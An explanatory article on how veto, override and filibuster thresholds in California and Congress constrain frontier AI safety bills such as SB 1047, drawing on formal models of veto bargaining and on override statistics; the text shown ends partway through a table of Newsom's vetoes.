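# Vetoes, veto overrides and the Senate filibuster as obstacles to frontier AI safety bills

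## The votes a bill needs in California and in Congress

In the United States, a bill can fail even with majority support in both legislative chambers. A bill normally needs a majority in each chamber and then goes to the governor or president, who can sign or veto it. The chambers can override a veto, but only with a larger majority. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can also keep most bills from a final vote.

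California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) passed the state Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the state Senate by 30 to 9 in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and it never became law.

A frontier AI safety bill puts duties on the developers of the most capable AI models to prevent severe harm. According to the summary in Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a full shutdown capability and a written safety and security protocol before training a covered model.

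A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. The pivotal voter is the legislator whose vote decides whether a bill reaches the number of votes it needs. If members are ranked from strongest supporter to strongest opponent and a bill needs 41 votes, the 41st member is pivotal. An override is a legislative vote that makes a vetoed bill law without the executive's consent. A veto-proof margin is a passing vote at least as large as an override requires.

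The formal threshold is the number of votes the rules require, but the effective threshold, meaning the votes and consents a bill needs in practice, may be higher. In October 2024, CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California's government, counted 62 Democrats in the Assembly and 31 in the Senate. An override takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so Democrats could have overridden Governor Newsom, a member of their own party, without Republican votes. But the legislature had not overridden any governor since 1979.

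### Passage in California

Article IV of the *Constitution of the State of California* (California State Assembly, 2017) gives the Assembly 80 members and the Senate 40. A bill passes a house only if a majority of all its members vote for it by roll call. An ordinary bill therefore needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate.

The California constitution sets vote thresholds as shares of the whole membership, so a member who abstains or is absent has the same effect as one who votes no. A bill that gets 40 ayes and no noes in the Assembly fails. SB 1047 got 48 Assembly votes, which was three-quarters of the votes cast but only 60 per cent of the 80 seats, and six short of the 54 needed for an override. No vote was recorded for 16 seats. A vacant seat seems to have the same effect. CalMatters gave the override number as 54 when the Assembly had 79 sitting members, although two-thirds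 of 79 would round up to 53.

In California, an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately, needs votes from two-thirds of the membership of each house, or 54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. An urgency bill therefore reaches the governor having already received as many votes as a veto override requires. An ordinary regulatory bill, which takes effect on a later 1 January, can reach the governor with 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate.

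### The governor's decision

The governor has three options, which Capitol Weekly's *How much time does the California governor have to act on bills?* sets out: sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The deadlines stand in section 10 of Article IV, which Justia's *California Constitution* reproduces. While the legislature is sitting, the governor generally has 12 days from the day the bill arrives. Two longer periods cover the rush of bills at the end of each year's work:

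- In the odd-numbered first year of the two-year session, the governor has 30 days from the start of the long autumn recess.
- In the even-numbered second year, the governor has until 30 September for bills that the houses passed before 1 September.

SB 1047 came under the 30 September deadline, and Newsom acted with a day to spare.

In California, a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing. Even when the end of a special session prevents the governor from returning a bill, it becomes a statute unless the governor files a veto with the Secretary of State within 12 days.

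California's governor also cannot strike out individual parts of a regulatory bill. The state constitution lets the governor reduce or eliminate items of spending and approve the rest of a bill. Safety duties on AI developers are not spending items, so the governor has to accept or reject them together. A governor who wants different duties must get the bill amended before it passes, or veto it and wait for another.

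### Overriding a veto, and the time allowed

The governor returns a vetoed bill, with objections, to the house where it began. That house enters the objections in its journal and reconsiders the bill. The bill becomes a statute if two-thirds of the membership of each house then vote for it by roll call, which takes 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 27 in the 40-member Senate. The California Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), a list of pending vetoes from 8 October 2024, shows "Vote required: 27" beside the bills.

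An override needs the required votes in both houses, so 27 Assembly members or 14 senators can block one by voting no or not voting. The houses also don't have to hold an override vote. In Capitol Weekly's *Considering vetoed bills in California* (2025), Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist who writes on legislative procedure, reads the state constitution's phrase "if each house then passes the bill" as leaving that choice to them.

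The California legislature sets its own deadline for reconsidering a veto, in the joint rules that the two houses adopt for each session; the constitution sets none. Joint Rule 58.5 allows 60 days, not counting days when the legislature is in joint recess, and Rule 50.5 makes these calendar days. The wording on vetoes is the same in the 2023–24 rules, which were in force when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*), and the 2025–26 rules (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). How much time the 60 days give depends on the year.

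California's legislature has 60 calendar days to override a veto, but the count stops during the autumn recess. In the first year of a session the houses leave in mid-September and return in early January, so for a bill that the governor vetoes in October the whole period falls in the new year. In January 2026 the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) still listed the previous autumn's vetoes for senators to consider. Micheli says the period runs into January and often early February, which looks about a month too short, since 60 days from the first Monday in January end in early March. The history of one Senate bill on Legiplex, a bill tracker, fits the later date. The governor vetoed that bill on 13 October 2025, and the Senate struck it from its file on 2 March 2026 with the entry "Veto sustained". The Senate had approved the final text by 32 votes to 8, five more than an override needs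 there, but the history shows no override vote between the two dates, and the veto stood because the time ran out.

An override is harder in the second year of a session. The houses go into final recess on 1 September, the governor has until 30 September to act on bills, and the constitution ends the session at midnight on 30 November. Recess days do not count towards the 60-day limit for an override, so the deadline for overriding a September veto is the end of the session. An override in those months is lawful, since the constitution exempts vetoed bills from its ban on passing ordinary bills after 31 August, but the houses are already in recess. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 30 September 2024, the day after the SB 1047 veto, is a recess journal under the heading "Final Recess".

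Joint Rule 52 provides for bringing them back:

- The leaders of the two houses, the Senate's president pro tempore and the Assembly's speaker, can recall the legislature by joint proclamation.
- Ten or more members can ask the leaders to do so, and the leaders must act on the request within 10 days.
- If either leader refuses, ten or more members can have the question put to the whole membership. The houses then reconvene if two-thirds of the members agree, on a date no more than 20 days after the petition.

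Even the slowest of these routes takes about a month, so there would have been time for it between the veto of SB 1047 and 30 November 2024. The leaders therefore cannot formally stop a recall that 54 Assembly members and 27 senators want. They can make it much harder, because a coalition without them needs two-thirds twice, first to reconvene in open defiance of the leadership and then to override the veto. A special session is not an obvious substitute, because only the governor can call one and the legislature may then legislate only on subjects the governor has named.

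Once the session has closed, the veto is final. Micheli (2024) states that the new members seated on 2 December 2024 could not vote on vetoes from the previous session. A legislator whose bill was vetoed must then introduce a new one, win 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate again, and send it back to the governor. After a veto in the first year of a session, the legislator can try again without waiting for the next session. The joint rules generally bar a member from introducing substantially the same bill twice in one session, but they make an exception if the governor vetoed the first.

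### The federal sequence

A bill passes each chamber of Congress with a majority of the members voting, provided that a quorum, more than half of the chamber, is present. If every seat is filled and every member votes, that means 218 of 435 votes in the House of Representatives and 51 of 100 in the Senate, or 50 if the vice president breaks a tie in the bill's favor. Absences can lower the number of votes needed in Congress, but in California it stays at 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate regardless of attendance.

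Most bills in the Senate must first get past the filibuster, the use of unlimited debate to keep a bill from a final vote. Ending debate on legislation requires a cloture vote of three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Opponents can force a cloture vote on the motion to take a bill up and again on the bill itself, so supporters may need 60 votes more than once. The pivotal voter is therefore the sixtieth senator, not the fifty-first, and normally belongs to the minority party if the majority has fewer than 60 seats.

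Two procedures avoid the cloture vote, but neither suits a frontier AI safety bill well. Unanimous consent passes a bill at once, but a single senator can block it by objecting. Budget reconciliation limits debate on certain budget bills, so a simple majority can pass them, but it excludes provisions that are not budgetary. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to such a provision, and keeping it in the bill then takes 60 votes. Money for a federal testing office might qualify, but a duty on developers to write and follow a safety protocol has little or no direct effect on federal spending or revenue, and would very probably be removed if a senator objected.

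Under Article I of the US Constitution, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill that has passed both chambers or return it to Congress. If the president does neither, the bill normally becomes law, as in California. But if Congress has adjourned and so prevented the bill's return, the unsigned bill dies. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it.

Overriding an ordinary veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. At full attendance, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can uphold the veto. Absences lower these numbers too. If only 90 senators vote, 60 are enough to override, the same number that cloture takes. Congress has no equivalent of California's 60-day limit and can take up a veto until its two-year term ends, when the bill dies.

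The Constitution sets the override rule, but the 60-vote rule is the Senate's own, and a simple majority of senators can set a precedent that lowers it. Democrats did this for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). In August 2026 the 60-vote rule still applied to legislation. President Donald Trump wanted to end it, but the Republican majority leader, John Thune, did not have the votes in his own party to do so.

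Democrats are due to take over both chambers in January 2027, as Cole (2026) reports in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*, so the decision about whether to keep the filibuster now falls to them. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said on 1 December 2026 that his caucus would soon discuss it, according to RedState's *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026), a partisan conservative article. The article also reports a prediction by the former federal prosecutor Bill Shipley that Democrats will leave the rule alone. Shipley is guessing about motives, but one of his reasons is arithmetic. Without the filibuster, a bill that Trump opposed would pass the Senate with 51 votes but would still need 67 to survive his veto. Ending the filibuster would therefore let a frontier AI safety bill become law with fewer than 60 senators only if the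 president was willing to sign it.

The table gives the formal thresholds with every seat filled.

| Step | Votes required | Counted against |
|---|---|---|
| California: pass an ordinary bill | 41 of 80 in the Assembly, 21 of 40 in the Senate | Full membership |
| California: override a veto | 54 in the Assembly, 27 in the Senate | Full membership |
| Congress: pass a bill | 218 of 435 in the House, 51 of 100 in the Senate, if all vote | Members voting |
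| US Senate: cloture on legislation | 60 | All senators |
| US Senate: unanimous consent | No objection from any senator | Not a counted vote |
| US Senate: budget reconciliation | 51, if all vote | Members voting |
| Congress: override a veto | 290 in the House, 67 in the Senate, if all vote | Members voting |

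## What formal models predict about vetoes and supermajorities

Sponsors write a bill knowing roughly who has to agree to it, so a veto or a two-thirds rule affects a bill's contents as well as its chances. Political scientists study this effect with formal models. They specify what each participant wants and the order in which participants act, then work out what each would do if all of them looked ahead. The best-known models come from research on school budgets, Congress and national governments, but they also fit a frontier AI safety bill because the steps are the same. Legislators write a text, a governor or president accepts or rejects all of it, and a fixed share of legislators can override a veto.

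### A proposer facing a yes-or-no vote

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) is a study of local referendums on public spending. In many US school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, the district falls back on an amount that the law prescribes. Romer and Rosenthal call whoever makes the proposal the setter, and assume the setter wants to spend as much as possible. Voters cannot amend the proposal, so they compare it only with the fallback. Voters who prefer a modest budget will still approve a large one if the fallback is worse for them.

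The setter can therefore get more when the fallback is worse for voters. Romer and Rosenthal's example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is nearly useless, the voters will approve an expensive new one. If it works well, they will approve only a cheaper one, or none. In Oregon, a school district could raise a sum without a vote that depended on its tax base in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a small 1916 base would spend more than similar districts with a large one, because a no vote there would leave the schools with almost nothing.

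Romer and Rosenthal's model covers a single vote in which the setter knows exactly what the voters want. Their follow-up article, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), added uncertain turnout and a series of elections.

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) reviews the research that applied this model to vetoes. The legislature becomes the setter, and the governor or president becomes the voter who can only say yes or no. California fits this well, since the governor cannot strike out parts of a regulatory bill. The veto model also adds the override pivot, the legislator whose vote decides whether an override succeeds. If the override pivot prefers the bill to existing law, a veto fails.

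### An example on a line of strictness

Suppose a single number measures how strict a state's rules for AI developers are, and existing law is at 0. The sponsors, who have majority support in both houses, most want a law at 8. The governor most wants 3, and the override pivot 5. Each accepts a bill if it is closer to their ideal than existing law is.

Existing law is at 0, and the governor's ideal is 3 steps away. The governor accepts a bill at 5 because it is 2 steps from that ideal. A bill at 6 is 3 steps away, as far as existing law, so the governor accepts anything below 6. The override pivot's ideal is 5 steps from existing law, so by the same reasoning the pivot accepts anything below 10. In general, a person's limit is twice their ideal minus the position of existing law. When existing law is at 0, everyone whose ideal is more than half as strict as a bill accepts the bill.

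Cameron and McCarty give the solution as a formula. Where the sponsors want stricter rules than the governor and the pivot do, and existing law is more lenient than either would like, the bill that the sponsors send is

b = min{c, max{2o − q, 2p − q}}

Here c is the sponsors' ideal, o the override pivot's, p the governor's and q the existing law. The sponsors need the support of only the governor or the override pivot, so they can send a bill as strict as the higher of the two limits allows, but never stricter than their own ideal. With the numbers above, the higher limit is 10 and the sponsors send 8. If nobody expects the legislature to override, the pivot's limit drops out of the formula and the sponsors send a bill just under the governor's limit of 6. A usable override therefore lets them send a bill about two steps stricter.

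The position of existing law matters too, as it did for the old bridge. The table shows the strictest bill the sponsors can pass for three positions of existing law, with everyone's ideals unchanged.

| Existing law | Override usable | Override not used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Just under 6 |
| 2 | Just under 8 | Just under 4 |
| 3 | Just under 7 | No stricter bill passes |

Passing a weak law first can therefore prevent the sponsors from passing a strong one later. If they settle for a law at 2, the governor will later veto any bill at 4 or above, although he or she would have signed a bill at almost 6 when the law stood at 0. The calculation assumes that nobody's ideal changes between the two bills. A first law might change minds by showing that developers can comply at little cost, and then the limits would rise.

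In this version of the model, the governor signs the bill at 8 even though it is further from the governor's ideal than existing law. Cameron and McCarty assume that an executive signs any bill that would survive a veto, because being overridden does the executive some harm. The override rule therefore determines the outcome even though no veto or override occurs. They conclude that nobody can judge the power of a veto by how rarely executives use it.

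The same caution applies to overrides. California's legislature has not overridden a governor since 1979, but this alone does not prove that the override power has no effect, because governors might be signing every bill that could survive a veto. If so, they would not veto bills that had passed with two-thirds of both houses. The Senate bill that passed by 32 votes to 8 was vetoed, and the veto stood because time ran out. This suggests that at least one governor was not deterred by a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

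California has two override pivots because an override needs both houses. They are the 54th strictest of the 80 Assembly members and the 27th strictest of the 40 senators. The more lenient of the two sets the limit on what can pass over a veto.

### Pivotal politics and the gridlock interval

In the US Senate, the filibuster adds another person whose consent counts. Keith Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), argues that the decisive vote on a bill in Congress is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a possible veto. The vote that completes a simple majority matters less. Lecture slides from the University of Georgia set out his order of moves:

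1. The median legislator, the one in the middle of the ranking, proposes a bill.
2. The filibuster pivot, the senator whose vote decides cloture, blocks the bill or lets it proceed.
3. The president signs or vetoes it.
4. The veto pivot, which is Krehbiel's name for the override pivot, upholds or defeats the veto.

The gridlock interval is the range of existing laws that no bill can change. Suppose that the president is more lenient on AI developers than nearly all members of Congress, and that existing law lies between the ideal points of the override pivot and the filibuster pivot. If a majority tries to make the law stricter, the president vetoes the bill, and the override pivot and everyone more lenient uphold the veto. If a majority tries to relax the law, the 41 strictest senators filibuster. The law stays where it is, although the median legislator would like to move it. Nyhan (2010)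 notes that this account assumes a president near one extreme. If the president is more moderate than the override pivot, the interval starts at the president's ideal point instead of the override pivot's.

According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture (2020), Krehbiel's theory implies that Congress passes less when the gridlock interval is wide and that moderate laws are the hardest to change. The lecture's example of gridlock is family leave, where the median legislator wanted a change but the president and the veto pivot both preferred existing law. *New Directions in Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and Gibson, 2020) recounts that President George H. W. Bush vetoed the Family and Medical Leave Act, and that Democrats enacted family leave in 1993 as soon as they had regained the presidency.

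A numerical example shows when the filibuster matters. On a scale of strictness, existing law is at 0 and the median senator wants 8. If senators are ranked from strictest to most lenient, the sixtieth wants 3.5 and accepts anything below 7, because it is closer to 3.5 than existing law is. The sixty-seventh wants 3 and accepts anything below 6.

- With a president at 9, who would sign anything the Senate could pass, the sixtieth senator's limit applies and the bill comes out just under 7. Without the filibuster it would be 8.
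- With a president at 1, who would sign only bills below 2, supporters need the sixty-seventh senator, and the bill comes out just under 6. Ending the filibuster would change nothing.

If senators are ranked from strictest to least strict on AI regulation, the sixty-seventh can never be stricter than the sixtieth. So whenever a bill has to survive a veto, the override sets the tighter limit and the filibuster is redundant. Bill Shipley's prediction that Democrats will leave the 60-vote rule alone relies on a specific case of this arithmetic.

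Krehbiel also uses the model to explain why divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other a chamber of Congress, seems to matter so little. He argues that gridlock, which journalists often blame on divided government, is normal even when one party holds the presidency and both chambers, because that party seldom has 60 senators. The laws that do pass therefore tend to have bipartisan support. Cameron and Gibson similarly claim that nearly every important law since the Second World War passed with a supermajority.

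California has no filibuster pivot. In the example on the line, the gridlock interval runs from the override pivot at 5 to the sponsors at 8 if the override is usable. If nobody uses the override, the interval runs from 3 to 8.

### The number of veto players and the distance between them

George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, presents a theory of how easily parliamentary and presidential governments can change existing policy. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart and, where they decide by simple majority, as each becomes more cohesive. Cohesion is how closely the members of a collective player, such as a chamber, agree with one another. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, applies the framework across countries and sets out to compare institutions without ranking them.

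Tsebelis measures the room for change by the winset, the set of policies that everyone whose agreement is necessary prefers to the existing one. In the California example without an override, the winset is every bill between 0 and 6. Suppose the attorney general must also approve AI rules. An attorney general whose ideal is 6 accepts every bill that the governor accepts, so the winset stays the same. Tsebelis calls a player who makes no difference absorbed. If the attorney general's ideal is 1, the winset shrinks to bills between 0 and 2. An extra veto player therefore matters only if that player's position lies outside the range of the others.

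*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) illustrates absorption with a French case. French governments can legislate by ordinances, which need the president's signature. The signature is a formality when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. François Mitterrand, a president of the left, faced a majority of the right and refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

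Belonging to the same party does not guarantee that one veto player absorbs another. Tsebelis writes that if parties were fully united, a party controlling both chambers and the presidency would be a single veto player. American parties are not that united, so he treats the House, the Senate and the president as three players whose distance from one another varies. California in 2024 is consistent with this view, since Democrats held the governorship and both houses, and the governor still vetoed SB 1047. Applying the theory to an AI bill therefore requires measuring the players' positions on AI, which may have little to do with party.

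Supermajority rules also shrink the winset, the set of alternatives that can beat the existing policy. When several issues are at stake, simple majority rule nearly always leaves some such alternative, but Tsebelis shows that a higher threshold may leave none. Sponsors must concede more to reach a higher threshold when legislators' views are further apart. If the 54th strictest Assembly member wants much the same bill as the 41st, the sponsors give up little to reach two-thirds, but in a divided chamber the 54th member may want a very different bill.

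Absences also raise the share of votes a proposal needs. Tsebelis calculates that where a rule requires a majority of all members and a quarter of them are absent, a proposal needs two-thirds of those present. With 16 Assembly votes missing, as on SB 1047, the 41 needed to pass a bill are 64 per cent of the votes cast, and the 54 needed to override a veto are 84 per cent.

### The smallest winning coalition

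William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) considers contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the winners divide the prize among themselves. Riker argued that players who know how many votes they need will build a coalition just large enough to win, because each further member takes a share of the prize and adds nothing. When they are unsure who will stay loyal, they recruit some spare members. On this principle, known as the size principle, the sponsors of a California bill stop at a bare majority of each house if they expect a signature, and at two-thirds if they expect a veto. The two-thirds requirement adds 13 Assembly members and six senators to the smallest winning coalition. These extra members like the bill less than the other supporters do, and any concession made to win their votes changes the bill for the whole coalition.

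SB 1047 passed with seven more votes than it needed in the Assembly and nine more in the Senate, margins that the simplest form of the principle does not predict. An extra supporter of a safety bill takes nothing away from the others, because they are not dividing a prize. The principle is probably a better guide to how much sponsors will concede than to how many votes a bill will get. Once they have a majority in both houses and expect a signature, they have little reason to weaken the bill to win over more members.

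### Why vetoes happen when both sides could foresee them

In formal models of veto bargaining, legislators never send a bill that ends in a veto if everyone knows everyone else's preferred policy. Cameron and Gibson compare vetoes to strikes, lawsuits and wars, which the parties could avoid by agreeing in advance to the eventual outcome if they could foresee it. In these models, a veto therefore requires uncertainty as well as disagreement. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) presents three small models, each isolating one or two elements of the bargaining. In the third, a president uses vetoes to build a reputation and so wins concessions from Congress. In another, as Cameron and Gibson describe it, override attempts result from uncertainty about who the override pivot will be.

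On the same line, with nobody using the override, the sponsors still want 8 but are unsure whether the governor's ideal is 3 or 5. A governor at 3 signs anything below 6, and a governor at 5 signs anything below 10. The sponsors can send a bill just under 6, which either governor would sign, or the bill they want, at 8. A governor at 5 would sign the bill at 8, but a governor at 3 would veto it and leave the law at 0.

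Let π be the probability that the governor is at 3. The safe bill leaves the sponsors 2 steps from their ideal. The bill at 8 leaves them 8 steps away with probability π and otherwise gives them their ideal, so the average distance is 8π. The bill at 8 is therefore the better choice if 8π is less than 2, or π is below one quarter. Cameron and McCarty's general condition gives the same threshold, π < (c + q − 2e)/(c − q), where e is the ideal of the more resistant governor.

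Sponsors who put the chance of a resistant governor at one in five will therefore send the bill at 8, and one time in five they will get a veto. Their choice is reasonable given what they know, though after a veto it will look like a blunder, because a bill at 5.9 would have become law and both the governor and the sponsors would have preferred it to no law.

The gamble becomes more attractive as the two sides move apart. Suppose the governor's ideal is either 1 or 3. The safe bill is now just under 2, which the sponsors hardly value. The risky bill is just under 6, and by the same calculation it is the better choice if the chance that the governor's ideal is 1 is below two-thirds. Sponsors may then send a bill they expect the governor to veto. Cameron and McCarty state the general prediction that vetoes become more likely as the expected distance between the executive and the legislature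 grows.

The sponsors could ask the governor for their ideal point, but the answer may not be honest. A governor whose ideal is 5 would sign a bill at 8 but prefers one near 6, and so has a reason to claim an ideal of 3. Cameron and McCarty describe a 1989 model by Steven Matthews in which veto threats still convey some information. Presidents who are happy with the legislature's bill have no reason to threaten a veto, so the legislature can infer from a threat that the president is not one of them. The legislature makes some concession in response, although it cannot tell whether the president is bluffing.

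A veto also need not be final. Suppose the sponsors have an even chance of sending a second bill after a veto, and that this bill would be just under 6. If a governor at 5 signs the bill at 8, the result is 3 steps from the governor's ideal. If the governor vetoes it, the result is equally likely to be the second bill, about 1 step away, or existing law, 5 steps away, so the average distance is also about 3. If the chance of a second bill is any higher, the governor vetoes a bill that they prefer to existing law, because they expect a better one. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto.

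The sponsors also take more risk if they have a chance of a second attempt. If that chance is even, they will try the bill at 8 as long as the probability of a governor at 3 is below two-fifths. With only one attempt, that probability must be below one quarter. In California a second attempt is easiest after a veto in the first year of a session.

Cameron argues that a minor bill usually disappears after a veto, while an important one has determined backers who bring it back, so both sides can hold out. According to Cameron and McCarty's summary, the model predicts that when the branches disagree, an important bill is more likely than a minor one to be vetoed and to pass again afterwards, and that the repassed bill is likely to contain smaller concessions.

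### Objections, and the modellers' replies

A frontier AI bill settles both which developers it covers and what they must do, so its strictness is not really one number. A governor could want wider coverage with lighter duties. One-dimensional models cannot represent a governor who objects to a bill's approach but would sign a different bill of equal strictness. Cameron and McCarty argue that most of these models' predictions survive with several dimensions, as long as the legislature acts as one player. Tsebelis's theory works with any number of dimensions, and his 1995 article illustrates the winset with a legislature that sets defence and social security budgets together. But Cameron and McCarty concede that nobody had worked out how veto bargaining proceeds with both several dimensions and hidden preferences, which most real bills involve.

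Full-information models assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferred policy. Models with uncertainty drop that assumption, which also lets them explain why vetoes occur at all. But there is evidence against the uncertainty models too. Cameron and McCarty report a study by John Gilmour, who checked newspaper coverage and found that reporters had predicted most vetoes. Legislators presumably could have predicted them as well. Gilmour took this as support for models in which legislators provoke vetoes to make the president look bad to voters.

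Krehbiel's model has no parties, only individuals with positions. One reply is that the legislature's position in a model can belong to whoever controls the agenda. Cameron and McCarty think of the median member but allow readers to substitute a party leader, and Cameron and Gibson mention versions with a powerful Speaker who can keep bills off the floor. Krehbiel's later work with Meirowitz and Wiseman, *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking* (2013), does include parties, and gives the minority some procedural rights and resources, though fewer than the majority's. Agenda control matters a great deal for overrides in California, because neither house has to hold an override vote. If the leaders do not bring a veto to the floor, the override pivot's opinion of the bill has no effect, and the governor's limit of 6 applies even though the pivot would accept 8.

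The line also leaves out reputation and retaliation, though later models include reputation. Cameron and McCarty describe McCarty's 1997 model, in which the president and Congress bargain over one issue after another. A new president may veto an acceptable bill to look tougher on the next one. Congress expects this and makes larger concessions early in the president's term. They also cite David Primo, who showed that when both sides know each other's preferences, any number of further rounds over the same bill produces the same result as one round. Neither side can credibly threaten to retaliate, because the other can always hold out for existing law.

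Neither Primo's result nor McCarty's model covers a governor who retaliates against a legislator's override vote by vetoing another of their bills. McCarty's model links issues only through what Congress learns about the president. This is the most serious gap for California. In the worked example, the override pivot's only reason to act is that they prefer a law at 8 to a law at 0. A legislator who needs the governor's signature on a dozen other bills may reasonably let the veto stand, which would make the override unusable in practice even though the rules allow it.

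### Observations that would count against each model

The setter model predicts that the fallback affects what passes, so Romer and Rosenthal proposed the Oregon school districts as a test. If competition rather than the setter decided budgets, districts with small and large 1916 bases would spend the same, other things being equal. Laboratory evidence suggests that the model overstates how much proposers can get. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Cameron and McCarty report that people reject low offers that the theory predicts they will accept, and that proposers offer more than it predicts. They add that the game differs from a veto in several ways, but the results are still a reason to doubt that a governor at 3 would sign a bill at 5.9, which that governor would barely prefer to no bill. Sponsors who sent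 5 instead would give up a little strictness for a smaller risk of a veto.

The pivotal politics model would fail if Congress often changed laws inside the gridlock interval, or if a party that won control of both branches passed many more laws even though the pivots had hardly moved. This is hard to test because laws and legislators must be placed on the same scale. McCarty and Poole tested a general form of the agenda-control model on presidents and Congress and found strong evidence for its basic structure, but rejected several of its predictions. They suggest this is because presidents influence the agenda before Congress writes a bill, or because Congress does not know what the president will accept.

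Large policy changes in systems with many veto players who are far apart on policy would count against Tsebelis's theory. A lack of change would be no evidence either way, because he claims only that a large winset makes change possible. In a study he summarises in the 2000 paper, countries with more veto players passed fewer significant laws, as the theory predicts.

Veto bargaining models make the most specific predictions. Cameron and Gibson reason that sponsors who want to override a veto should aim for about two-thirds of the vote, so the passage and override votes should both be close to that. Sponsors who want a bill signed can pass it with fewer votes, but if it is vetoed, nobody should attempt an override. A bill that returns after a veto should contain a concession. Evidence against the theory would therefore include override attempts that fail by a wide margin, vetoes of bills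 with overwhelming support, and vetoed bills that return unchanged.

Cameron and Gibson found all three in Congress. Presidents vetoed 167 bills between 1975 and 2018, and Congress tried to override 90 of the vetoes and succeeded 28 times. In the House, 24 of the 40 failed attempts fell short by at least 29 votes, and in the Senate 10 of the 22 failures fell short by at least six. Nine of the successful overrides had at least 29 votes to spare in the House and six in the Senate, so those presidents had little hope when they vetoed. The House also voted 54 times to repeal all or part of the Affordable Care Act in the first four years after Republicans won it in 2010, with no chance of success. Cameron and Gibson conclude that many such votes now serve to impress a party's own activists, but they maintain that the older models still predict which laws change, even if they no longer explain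 much of the voting.

Override rates are harder to interpret than they look. An article in *Political Analysis* found that overrides succeeded less often than the bargaining models seemed to predict. Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, replied that the article had mixed three situations:

- If the president is more extreme than any likely override pivot, Congress is really bargaining with the pivot, and about half of the override attempts should succeed.
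- If every likely pivot is further from Congress than the president is, overrides are hopeless and should hardly ever happen.
- If the two ranges overlap, the success rate should lie somewhere in between.

Cameron accepts that a model should be abandoned if the data contradict it in the situation it was designed for. But some mixture of the three could produce almost any overall success rate up to a half, so a test has to classify the vetoes before counting the overrides. This is fairly simple for California, because the roll calls show which vetoed bills had already won 54 Assembly votes and 27 Senate votes. If governors regularly veto such bills and the legislature lets the vetoes stand, sponsors are bargaining with the governor rather than the override pivot, and the governor's limit is the one that matters.

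## How often vetoes are overridden, in California and other states

The power to override a veto helps a bill's sponsors only if the governor expects the legislature to use it. California's legislature last overrode a bill veto in July 1979 and a budget-item veto in February 1980. Governors have vetoed about 9,500 bills since then, many of which had passed with more than the 54 Assembly votes and 27 Senate votes needed for an override.

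### Overrides up to 1980

Accounts date California's last veto override to either 1979 or 1980, depending on whether they count budget items as well as bills. Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides* lists both kinds. In July 1979 the legislature overrode Governor Jerry Brown twice in 11 days, on a retroactive pay rise for state employees and on Assembly Bill 580, which restricted the sale of insurance by bank holding companies. In February 1980 it overrode his veto of an appropriation in Senate Bill 190.

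In March 1980 the Los Angeles Times reported that the legislature had overridden Brown four times in eight months, and that legislators and lobbyists by then had little fear of his veto, according to the paper's later article *Once California's governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision*. Alex Vassar, a historian at the California State Library, lists three overrides for 1979 and none for 1980. The Times may have counted the budget item overridden in February 1980, which Vassar's list doesn't include.

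Vassar (2012), in *Blakeslee Attempts Veto Override*, gives the yearly totals since 1921:

| Year | Governor | Majority in Senate / Assembly | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | James Rolph (R) | Republican / Republican | 17 |
| 1939 | Culbert Olson (D) | Republican / Democratic | 3 |
| 1941 | Culbert Olson (D) | Republican / Democratic | 8 |
| 1946 | Earl Warren (R) | Republican / Republican | 1 |
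| 1974 | Ronald Reagan (R) | Democratic / Democratic | 1 |
| 1977 | Jerry Brown (D) | Democratic / Democratic | 1 |
| 1979 | Jerry Brown (D) | Democratic / Democratic | 3 |

That makes 34 overrides, 28 of them before 1945. Eleven of the 17 overrides of Rolph's vetoes came on a single day, during a Depression-era fight over economic proposals. Overrides were already rare in California before 1980, and there have been none since.

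### The vetoes since 1980

California's Senate Office of Research counted 8,710 vetoes over four decades without an override, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto*, published after Newsom had finished acting on the 2021 bills. He vetoed another 757 bills between 2022 and 2026, which brings the total to 9,467, or 9,533 if the office's count did not include his 66 vetoes of 2021.

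*How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (Micheli, 2025) gives the figures for Newsom's record up to 2025, and *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term* (KALW, 2026) gives those for his last year.

| Year | Bills reaching Newsom | Vetoed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 172 | 16.5% |
| 2020 | 428 | 56 | 13.1% |
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
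| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
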